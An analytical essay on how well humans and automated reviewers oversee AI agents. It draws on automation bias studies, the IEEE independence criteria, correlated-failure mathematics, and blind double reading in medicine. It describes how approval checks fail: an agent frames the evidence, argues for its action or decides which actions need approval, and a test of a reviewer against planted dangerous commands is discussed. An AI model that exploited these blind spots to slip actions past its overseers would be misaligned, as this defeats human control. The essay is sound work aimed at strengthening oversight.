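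Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people working alone, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In the later experiments, time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback on each answer changed overall accuracy, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered it. According to an Ars Technica article by Orland on "cognitive surrender", participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

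Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgment as their own with little scrutiny. The name may be too harsh, because participants had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged the chatbot, and ordinary chatbots are good at short puzzles, so it was reasonable to rely on one. Their confidence is harder to defend. Using the chatbot made people more confident even when it had led them to a wrong answer, and confident people are less likely to recheck their answers.

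Physicians have more knowledge to help them resist faulty advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of whether doctors follow faulty diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases using their usual reference works and, if they chose, ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

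*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 22 doctors whose AI advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, and 22 who received faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The doctors' training and professional knowledge didn't protect them from bad advice they were free to ignore, though the trial was small and used written cases. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

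### Losing the skill to check

All these experiments lasted hours at most. Over months, a person who relies on a machine may also lose the ability to do the work, and with it the ability to recognize when the machine has done it badly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

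Some clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths but still performed some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

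This measures the kind of skill a checker needs, because it shows what the doctors could find by themselves. It doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the system, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have fallen out of the habit of searching closely, which they could probably recover faster.

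The evidence is thinner for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These shortcuts may weaken oversight, but neither finding shows that approvers catch fewer dangerous actions after a year with an agent than at the start.

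Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. A study that compares people before and after they start using AI would miss this, because a junior programmer who has always worked with an agent has no earlier ability to lose. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to stay in practice, as the Straits Times column notes, but this assumes the pilots have already learned how.

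Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but only longer observation could show whether people fail to adapt.

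### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice. Beck and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed humans overall. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that doctors can also fail to use good advice. In this trial, half of 50 physicians had access to a language model in addition to their usual resources, but their diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of the other half. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources.

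If the physicians had adopted the model's best answers, they would have gained most of those 16 points. Some may have rejected correct suggestions. Others may never have received them, because the researchers wrote the questions for the model's solo test, while the physicians had to write their own. In either case, simply teaching doctors to distrust the model would have given up some of that possible gain.

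The same is true of Skitka's aid, which caused many errors and still improved the students' overall results.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 difficult ones. If every event matters equally, following the aid is the better policy. If a mistake on a difficult event is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as one on an ordinary event, the aid does harm on balance. For an AI agent the ratio can be far higher, since a needless refusal may waste a few minutes while a wrongly approved deletion may destroy a company's database.

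In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Access therefore raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). Any current chatbot would be right more often than that on short puzzles, so trusting it is sensible on average, which makes the habit hard to break. But a company employs an approver to catch the rare request on which the agent is wrong.

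Checking also takes time. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, 100 requests take 50 minutes a day. With one dangerous request every ten working days, the employee reads for more than eight hours to find each one. A company might gladly pay for those hours to protect a production database, but the employee loses nearly an hour of their own work every day and in most weeks finds nothing dangerous.

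## What makes a checker independent of the system being checked?

A company that doubts its approvers could move the decision to people who don't use the agent, such as another department or an outside firm. Software engineers call this arrangement independent verification and validation. In an annex to its standard 1012, IEEE (2005), a professional body for engineers, breaks independence down into three kinds:

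- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in building the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools to test the solution.
- Managerial independence: the checkers work for a separate organization, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and can report what they find without the developers' consent.
- Financial independence: someone other than the developers controls the checkers' budget, so the development side can't cut a check short by diverting its money.

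Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, takes the same three kinds from the standard's 2012 edition. Regulators generally require all three only for the most critical software, such as programs whose failure could kill people. The annex also describes weaker forms, including checking by the developers' own colleagues. IEEE warns that these colleagues can overlook an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it.

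By these criteria, a person who approves an AI agent's actions can be financially independent of the agent's developer but have very little technical independence. An accounts clerk, for example, isn't employed by the developer. But the clerk reads each request in a window that the agent's software fills in, and seldom has time to form a separate view of the task.

Even separate organizations can share a source of mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes two firms that meet all three of the standard's conditions but license the same AI model. If one firm uses the model to write a program and the other uses it to check that program, both may miss the same mistakes. The standard partly guards against this by requiring checkers to test any tool they share with the developers for errors that could mask a fault. However, it exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history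 of use, and a company could argue that a popular model qualifies.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated errors. Each team would write its own version of the same program, and a computer would run all the versions at once and use the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are unrelated, they fail together about once in a million runs.

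Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against those of a program they had good reason to trust.

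Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. One program failed on 323 inputs, and the same program from the other university failed on every one of them. If those two programs' failures had been unrelated, they would probably never have coincided.

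Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Four student programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

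Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Inexperience can't fully explain the shared faults, though, because the most experienced real-time programmer's program also had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem. They claim that extra versions may help less than the theory of unrelated failures predicts, not that they are useless.

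Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI systems. Ghanem reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the anti-missile program, using 23 models. Many of the versions failed together, mainly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a second study, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs' failures had been unrelated. Both are preprints that have not yet passed peer review.

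### The mathematics of shared difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who never meet can write programs that fail on the same inputs. For each input, it considers the share of all possible programmers who would get that input wrong. If this share is the same for every input, two separately written programs fail independently. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest, and the excess equals the variance of the share across inputs.

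The same reasoning applies to someone who checks another's work. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended it to methods of finding faults, and Ghanem applies it to a builder and a verifier. For an agent and its approver, the result is

escape rate = E[b(x) t(x)] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here x is a single case, such as an email the agent is about to send. The doer gets the case wrong with probability b(x), and the checker misses the error, if there is one, with probability t(x). E is the average over all cases, weighted by how often each kind comes up. E[b] is therefore the doer's overall error rate, and E[t] is the checker's miss rate if errors were equally likely in every case. If the doer's and checker's failures were unrelated, the escape rate, or the share of cases in which an error gets past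 the checker, would be E[b] times E[t].

The last term, the covariance, measures how much b and t rise and fall together. It is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases that the doer tends to get wrong. If the checker is instead best at catching errors in those cases, the covariance is negative, and fewer errors get past the checker than if the failures were unrelated.

The formula assumes that the two parties fail independently on each individual case, but their failures can still be correlated overall. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of flight control software, for which landing in turbulent wind is harder than level flight in calm air. If one program fails, the conditions were probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Influence is a separate problem. An agent's argument for a wrong action may cause an approver who reads it to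 miss the error, even in an easy case.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are easy and 10% are hard. The table gives hypothetical error rates for each kind.

| Kind of action | Share of actions | Doer errs | Checker misses the error | Error escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| All actions | 100% | 2.9% | 16% | 1.49% |

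If the failures were unrelated, the escape rate would be 2.9% × 16%, or 0.46%. The true rate is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 14%) = 1.49%. The difference of 1.03 percentage points is the covariance. Dividing the true rate by the one for unrelated failures gives the coincident-failure ratio:

1.49% ÷ 0.46% ≈ 3.2

This means errors get past both the doer and the checker about three times as often as their average rates suggest. A ratio of 1 means their failures are unrelated, and a ratio below 1 means the checker's strengths offset the doer's weaknesses.

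The same ratio also compares how often the checker misses the doer's own errors with how often it misses planted ones. This checker would miss 16% of errors planted evenly among all actions, but it misses 51% of the errors the doer actually makes (1.49 ÷ 2.9), because more than two thirds of those occur in hard cases. A company that tested its approver with evenly planted errors would expect it to catch 84% of the doer's errors, but it would catch 49%.

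The ratio is specific to each pair of approver and agent, because an approver may share blind spots with one agent and not with another. Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes. The ratio also doesn't measure competence. An approver who clicks yes to everything misses every error, in easy and hard cases alike, so the covariance is zero and the ratio is exactly 1. This useless approver therefore counts as fully independent of the agent.

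A second checker helps less if both checkers find the same cases hard. In the example, adding a second checker with the same miss rates, working separately, would lower the escape rate from 1.49% to 0.99%. If the company instead added someone who misses 17% of errors in easy cases and 7% in hard ones, the escape rate would fall to 0.11%, even though that person's average miss rate is also 16%. Littlewood and colleagues conclude more generally that repeating one method of checking brings diminishing returns, while adding a different method can work even better than it would if the two methods' failures were unrelated. They add that a method can find many faults without improving reliability much if those faults seldom cause failures. Similarly, an approver who stops ten unnecessary calendar entries but misses one fraudulent payment has caught many errors without preventing much harm.

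### Two checkers and 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic's test of planted commands allows a similar calculation for a real pair of checkers, the testers and the automated reviewer. Anthropic reports how many commands each checker caught in total and how many each caught that the other missed. The rest of this table is calculated from those numbers.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
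|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the two checkers' failures had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). The actual number was 110, a ratio of 1.1. Because the researchers planted the errors, this ratio compares two checkers, not a doer and a checker.

A ratio of 1.1 is weak evidence of independence, because the ratio would have been only 1.16 even if the testers had approved all 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. The testers' refusal rates are more informative. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. That is 6 refusals among the allowed commands, compared with about 16 if the failures were unrelated. Chance would rarely cause such a large shortfall if each session counts as a separate trial. But Anthropic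 doesn't report how many different commands it used, and the result would be less certain if a few commands were repeated many times.

Together the two checkers caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If the testers had caught 16 of the reviewer's misses, the combined figure would have been only 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they refused few dangerous commands. Some commands were also hard for both checkers, which more than halved the already small benefit.

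Neither checker saw the other's verdict, so the overlap reflects commands that both found hard to judge, not influence. Some of those commands probably looked harmless to both. The test can't show how testers would have behaved if they had known the reviewer had already approved a command. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer misses the agent's own mistakes more often than planted ones, which would be useful to know because Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer.

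Ghanem expects a person and a model to share fewer blind spots than two models do, because people and models learn in different ways from different material. As evidence, he points out that inputs altered to fool a machine classifier affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors became more alike as the models improved. People could therefore become more valuable as a second opinion, but only if they catch enough errors to make a difference. The testers' 6 out of 116 is a poor result, though attentive experts might do better.

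### Six ways to depend on an agent

Difficulty is only one reason an approver and an agent might fail together. An approver can also depend on the agent, or on the people who run it, in at least six ways. The table applies these to the invoice case, in which the user asked for "summary totals only" and the agent attached the raw rows.

| Kind of dependence | Example | Would moving the approval to another department remove it? |
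|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The approver sees only the file name on the prompt | No |
| Order | The approver reads the agent's reasons before opening the file | No |
| Tools | The approver asks the agent to summarize the file | Only if the department has its own way to open it |
| Criteria | The approver works from the agent's version of the task, which omits "summary totals only" | Only if the department receives the original instruction |
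| Incentives | The approver's own work can't continue until the email goes out | Usually |
| Employer | The approver reports to the manager responsible for the agent | Usually |

Dependence through tools is easy to overlook because the approver seems to be making an extra check. If the agent has mistaken the raw rows for a summary, its description of the file will probably repeat the mistake, and the approver will learn nothing new from it. Opening the file in a spreadsheet would be an independent check, because the spreadsheet displays the rows regardless of what the agent has concluded about them.

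A similar problem arises when the criteria for a check come from the system being checked. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that a coding agent that misreads a specification can write a program and a set of tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. A person who compares an action with the agent's plan runs the same risk, because the action may fit the plan when both are based on the same misreading of the instruction.

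The order in which an approver reads the material matters, even when they have all the evidence and the original instruction. Someone who reads the agent's conclusion first is primed by it, and Ghanem argues that their misses are then no longer independent of the agent's errors. Putting the approver in a separate department does not make the check independent if the request arrives with the agent's recommendation at the top.

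Sion and April also adapt managerial independence to AI agents. A verifier has this independence only if the builder's process doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier. Many approval arrangements would fail this test. If the agent decides which actions need approval, the approver never sees an action that the agent has wrongly classified as safe. Fixed rules that send every payment or external email to the approver avoid this problem for those actions.

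Incentives can weaken a check even when the checker has everything else it needs. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, called independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of verification. They warned that critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut it back when it is most necessary. An approver under the same pressure may choose to skip a check despite knowing what to look for.

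Independence can also be partial. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test its automated reviewer with 72 prompt injection scenarios. Anthropic couldn't see the scenarios, so it couldn't adjust the reviewer to pass them, which gave the test a form of technical independence. But Anthropic chose the tester and published the results itself, so the test lacked the full managerial and financial independence that the IEEE standard describes.

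### Does an independent checker know enough?

A checker with no ties to the agent or its user might also not know what the user wants. Someone from an outside firm who sees an email full of invoice rows can't tell whether the auditor asked for them. They would probably miss many dangerous actions and refuse many legitimate ones. Their coincident-failure ratio might still be close to 1, because ignorance of the task can make every case equally difficult.

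IEEE accepts part of this objection. Its annex allows a developer to use internal checkers when their knowledge of the system is worth more than an outsider's objectivity. It also describes an intermediate form, in which checkers from a separate organization work alongside the developers and review unfinished work. These checkers give faster feedback but lose some of their technical independence.

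An approver needs to know the task, the user's restrictions and the rules of the workplace, but can learn all of this without relying on the agent. The objection doesn't distinguish this knowledge from the agent's own account, which is what threatens independence. That account includes the agent's reading of the instruction and its reasons for thinking the action is right. A colleague of the user can know a great deal about the invoices and the auditor without having read it.

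A verifier can also get context without giving up independence if it works in the right order. In the procedure that Sion and April propose, the verifier first reads only the specification and a description of how other software can call the program. It writes tests from these and can't change them later. It then reads the program itself and may add tests for weaknesses it finds there. Because the first tests are fixed before the verifier sees the program, the builder's interpretation of the specification can't affect them.

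Sion and April tested part of this idea on three small software services with 46 seeded faults. A model that started without access to the builder's conversation detected more faults than the builder's own tests. It occasionally wrote a test that required the wrong behaviour, which resembles a false refusal by an approver. A verifier from a different AI provider didn't detect any more faults.

In this study, what the verifier had read mattered more than which company had made it. The study was small and the verifiers were models, so it doesn't show that people would benefit in the same way, or that a different provider never helps. But an approver could follow the same order with little extra effort. In the invoice case, the clerk would reread the user's instruction, open the attachment, decide whether the two match, and only then read the agent's reasons.

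### Which kinds of dependence matter most?

None of these studies compares all six kinds of dependence, so any ranking rests partly on judgment. Evidence probably comes first, because an approver can't notice a fact they aren't shown. In the worked example, making the checker perfect on easy actions would lower the escape rate only from 1.49% to 1.40%. If better evidence reduced misses on hard actions from 70% to 30%, the rate would fall to 0.69%. If the prompt left out the decisive fact in every hard case, the checker would miss all of those errors and the rate would rise to 2.09%.

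Criteria are nearly as important as evidence. An approver who has the complete file but the wrong instruction has no reason to object to raw rows. Tools matter mostly because a tool that depends on the agent can distort the evidence or the description of the task. Order matters less than evidence and criteria, because an approver who has the right file and the right instruction can still correct a bad first impression, though research on automation bias suggests that many people won't.

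An approver's incentives and employer matter less for honest mistakes. A clerk who reports to a different manager but sees the same prompt is just as likely to miss the raw rows. Incentives and employer matter more once the approver has noticed a problem, because someone worried about missing a deadline or losing a job may approve the action anyway.

Independent checks matter most when someone wants a bad action to go through. An employee who instructs an agent to pay a false supplier can also forge the supporting documents, as the bank employee Currier allegedly did for his loans. The approver would then need confirmation from the supplier's bank and from a manager who has nothing to gain from the payment.

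## Does a second person help if they have seen the first verdict?

European guidelines recommend that two specialists, called readers, examine the mammograms (breast X-rays) of every woman who attends screening. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In England, the screening software can hide the first reader's decision from the second by showing only the word "Entered". Only some centres use this setting, so in the others the second reader can see the first decision before making their own.

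*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The second reader was blind to the first decision for 34.2% of the women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see this also recalled her 67.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for blind readers. If seeing the decision caused the whole difference, about one in twelve of the agreements by readers who could see it came from copying.

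Seeing an all-clear made no such difference. Among women attending for the first time, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see that decision. First readers clear about 95% of women, so an all-clear only confirms what the second reader already expected, while a recall is unusual enough to change how they look at the image.

### How copying avoids a third opinion

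When two readers in England disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, a step called arbitration. If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, there is no disagreement to settle. At most centres she then goes for further tests without a third opinion, even if an arbiter would have cleared her.

| Result after arbitration | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader was blind |
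|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 100,000 women | 4,156 | 3,961 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 women | 855 | 877 |
| Share of recalls that were cancers | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Blind second reading was associated with about 200 fewer recalls per 100,000 women. After adjusting for age, earlier screening, centre and reader, Cooper and colleagues found that a 60-year-old at her first screening had about 8% lower odds of recall if the second reader was blind (odds ratio 0.923). For a woman of the same age who had been screened before, the odds were about 13% lower (odds ratio 0.871). The small difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance.

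Blinding may not explain all of this. First readers also recalled fewer women when reading was blind (5.09%) than when it was not (5.35%), although they had no earlier verdict to copy. Centres that use blind reading may have more experienced staff or serve different women. First readers may also decide differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict. But at the six centres that used both methods, the odds ratio was 0.883, so differences between centres probably don't explain the whole effect.

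### What a blind second reader adds

The English comparison measures the effect of hiding the first verdict, but not the value of having a second reader at all. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined that value in 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Neither reader saw the other's verdict, and a recall by either was enough to send the woman for tests.

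| | First reader | Added by the second reader | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 2,928 (3.0%) | 612 | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| False alarms per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The second reader found cancers that the first had missed, but with more false alarms for each one. Radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of each screening examination. If the two readings cost the same, the second cost at most €3.30 per examination, or about €4,000 for each additional cancer (99,013 ÷ 82 × €3.30), not counting follow-up tests. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, because a larger share of the invasive ones were low-grade.

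The Dutch figures also give a rough catch rate for errors a real first reader made. There were 866 known cancers, including 162 diagnosed between screenings and 6 found after staff who took the images raised concerns. The first reader found 616 (71%) and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. A reader of equal skill whose misses were unrelated to the first reader's would have caught about 178. The covariance model predicts this pattern when both parties find the same cases hard. The gap overstates the problem, though, because some of the 162 cancers were probably invisible or absent at screening. Both readers could also see whether the person who took the images would have recalled the woman, so they shared a source of influence.

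A second reading is worth having even if it catches only a third of the cancers the first reader missed, as long as missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm. Hiding the first verdict from the second reader preserves disagreements, but their effect depends on the screening programme's rules. In England, arbitration turns many of them into all-clears, so hiding the verdict mainly reduces false alarms. Where either reader can trigger a recall, hiding it should increase both the cancers found and the false alarms.

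Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that fits this expectation. With blind reading, the programme caught 83.1% of cancers, up from 75.5%, and the recall rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3%. In such a system one reader's recall is enough, so a second reader who copies it can't change the total. The increase therefore suggests that seeing an all-clear had discouraged some second readers from recalling women, though this effect doesn't appear in the English data.

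### Deferring to the senior reader

In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, second readers start without seeing the first reader's opinion or identity, but can choose to look at them. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 cases there in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less often with one who had less. The service didn't record which second readers had looked, but the pattern would be hard to explain if they had all read independently.

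Deference had no measurable effect on the number of cancers found, though the study covered only 11 readers and left out cancers diagnosed between screenings. It did reduce the arbiter's work, which a service that wanted to save time could mistake for an improvement. Pairs of readers with an agreement score of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than pairs with a score of 0.4. The score corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

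It often makes sense for a newcomer to defer to someone with 20 years of experience. But a second reader who defers is less likely to catch the senior reader's mistakes, which is when the patient most needs a second reading. Approvers who consider an AI agent a better programmer than themselves have the same reason to defer. De Vries and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong opinions from an AI system swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and swayed the least experienced most.

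### Medication checks on children's wards

Hospitals also use second checks for medicines, especially for children, whose doses depend on their weight. A children's hospital in Sydney required a second nurse to check most doses independently. Its policy barred the two nurses from sharing any details of the medicine beforehand and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. In 2016, researchers observed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check compared each dose with the patient's chart.

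| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a second check | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Checks that were fully independent | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete check | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

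Nurses almost always made the required check, but it was fully independent for only 1% of the doses that needed one. For nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something about what to expect. These primed checks brought no significant benefit. However, the range in brackets includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error, and only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether independent checking works because there were only 43 independent checks among more than 5,000 doses.

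Each check also took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. The researchers estimated that the checks used 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year.

When the check was optional, doses that received one had fewer errors, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one. A nurse who asks for a check because they are unsure about a dose gives the second nurse a specific question to answer, which may explain the lower error rate. But the nurses chose which doses to have checked, so other differences between the doses could also explain it, despite the researchers' adjustments.

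*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, finds too little evidence to conclude that two nurses do better than one. One of the studies was a randomized simulation with planted errors. Of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check, 7 detected the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. In some of the 14 double-checking pairs that missed the errors, the first nurse expressed a concern and the second gave false reassurance.

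### Why nurses tell each other the answer

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why the Sydney nurses mostly didn't follow a clear policy. A researcher spent 230 hours on three English children's wards, where most medicines required an independent second check, and interviewed staff and parents. Few of these checks took place as intended. One nurse described colleagues holding up a bottle and saying "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and the other person only answering yes or no.

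The hospitals required two registered nurses to sign for a dose. A primed check produces both signatures much faster than an independent one, and the record looks the same. Wards often had too few staff to free a second nurse for the whole procedure. Nurses prepared most medicines at the busy nurses' station because the designated rooms were cramped and often lacked a usable computer.

Nurses also doubted that repeated checks were necessary. One had given a child the same dose for three shifts and saw no reason to start again each time, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This reasoning is usually correct, but it can let an error made on Wednesday go unnoticed until Friday. Some staff also found the rules arbitrary. A salbutamol inhaler for asthma required one nurse, but the same inhaler with a plastic spacer required two.

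*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits improved adherence in some hospitals, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Studies often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, so a hospital could improve its score without making the checks more independent.

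Technology doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to take shortcuts. One of the English hospitals introduced barcode scanners to confirm the patient and the drug, but printers failed, spilled medicine made labels unreadable, and staff were often using the laptops for something else. Nurses overrode the system and signed by hand.

A second person can also check very little even when nobody has told them the answer. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids in a hospital, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check. They checked the dose most often, but in only 48% of cases. An organization therefore has to know what the second person checked, as well as what they had already been told.

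### Two people watching the same machine

In breast screening and on the wards, the first verdict comes from a person. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone when the first source of information was a machine. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

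Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss a problem the aid failed to flag. A trained person can check an instruction against the gauges when it appears, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them to check.

Two people may also each rely on the other, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants monitored an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than those working alone. Even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

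That combined result is worse than the loss of effort alone would suggest. Suppose that a person working alone finds 60% of failures. A partner who finds 25% fewer would find 45%, and if the two partners' misses were unrelated, the pair would find

1 − (0.55 × 0.55) ≈ 70%

which is still better than one person. The pairs in the experiments didn't achieve such a gain. Either people working alone already found nearly every failure, so there was little to add, or the partners tended to miss the same ones.

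When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Blinding alone may not have this effect, because a second reader who hasn't seen the first verdict may still relax, knowing that a colleague will examine the image. Feedback, however, doesn't make someone forget a verdict they have already seen. Loafing can also affect the first checker. Coolen and colleagues point out that their first readers might have read differently without a second reader as a safety net.

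### Blind verification of fingerprints

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner verify a fingerprint match. In blind verification, this examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same person.

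The researchers then looked at how other participants had independently judged the same pairs, which is comparable to blind verification. These second judgments would have exposed every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. The false matches seem to have been slips by individual examiners rather than mistakes that the images caused many examiners to make. A second look is especially useful against such slips, but it helps less with a faint tumour that most readers would overlook.

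There were very few false matches, and examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. No group in the comparison knew the first verdict, so it shows how many errors a blind verifier can catch, but not how many of those a verifier who knew the verdict would miss.

### From second readers to AI agents

A mammogram exists before anyone interprets it, but an approval prompt appears only after the agent has decided to act, so the approver always knows that decision. An organization can still hide the agent's reasons from the approver. If it uses two approvers, it can also hide the first person's answer from the second. Hiding the first answer is the closest equivalent to blind reading, and the screening results apply most directly to it.

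An agent's request also resembles an all-clear more than a recall, because it implies that nothing is wrong. In the English data, a visible all-clear didn't influence second readers, but the earlier Dutch comparison suggests that it can, which makes the English result less reassuring for approvers. Neither study shows how people respond to an all-clear that comes with an argument. A first reader in England leaves only a decision, and a nurse may mention a drug and a volume, but an agent can argue that its action is correct and answer objections.

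Agents are also right much more often than the verdicts that second readers copied. Only about one in five recalls in England turned out to be cancer, so a reader who copied a recall was usually repeating a false alarm. An approver who copies a reliable agent's verdict is almost always right, and so has even more reason to skip the check than the nurse with the unchanged dose.

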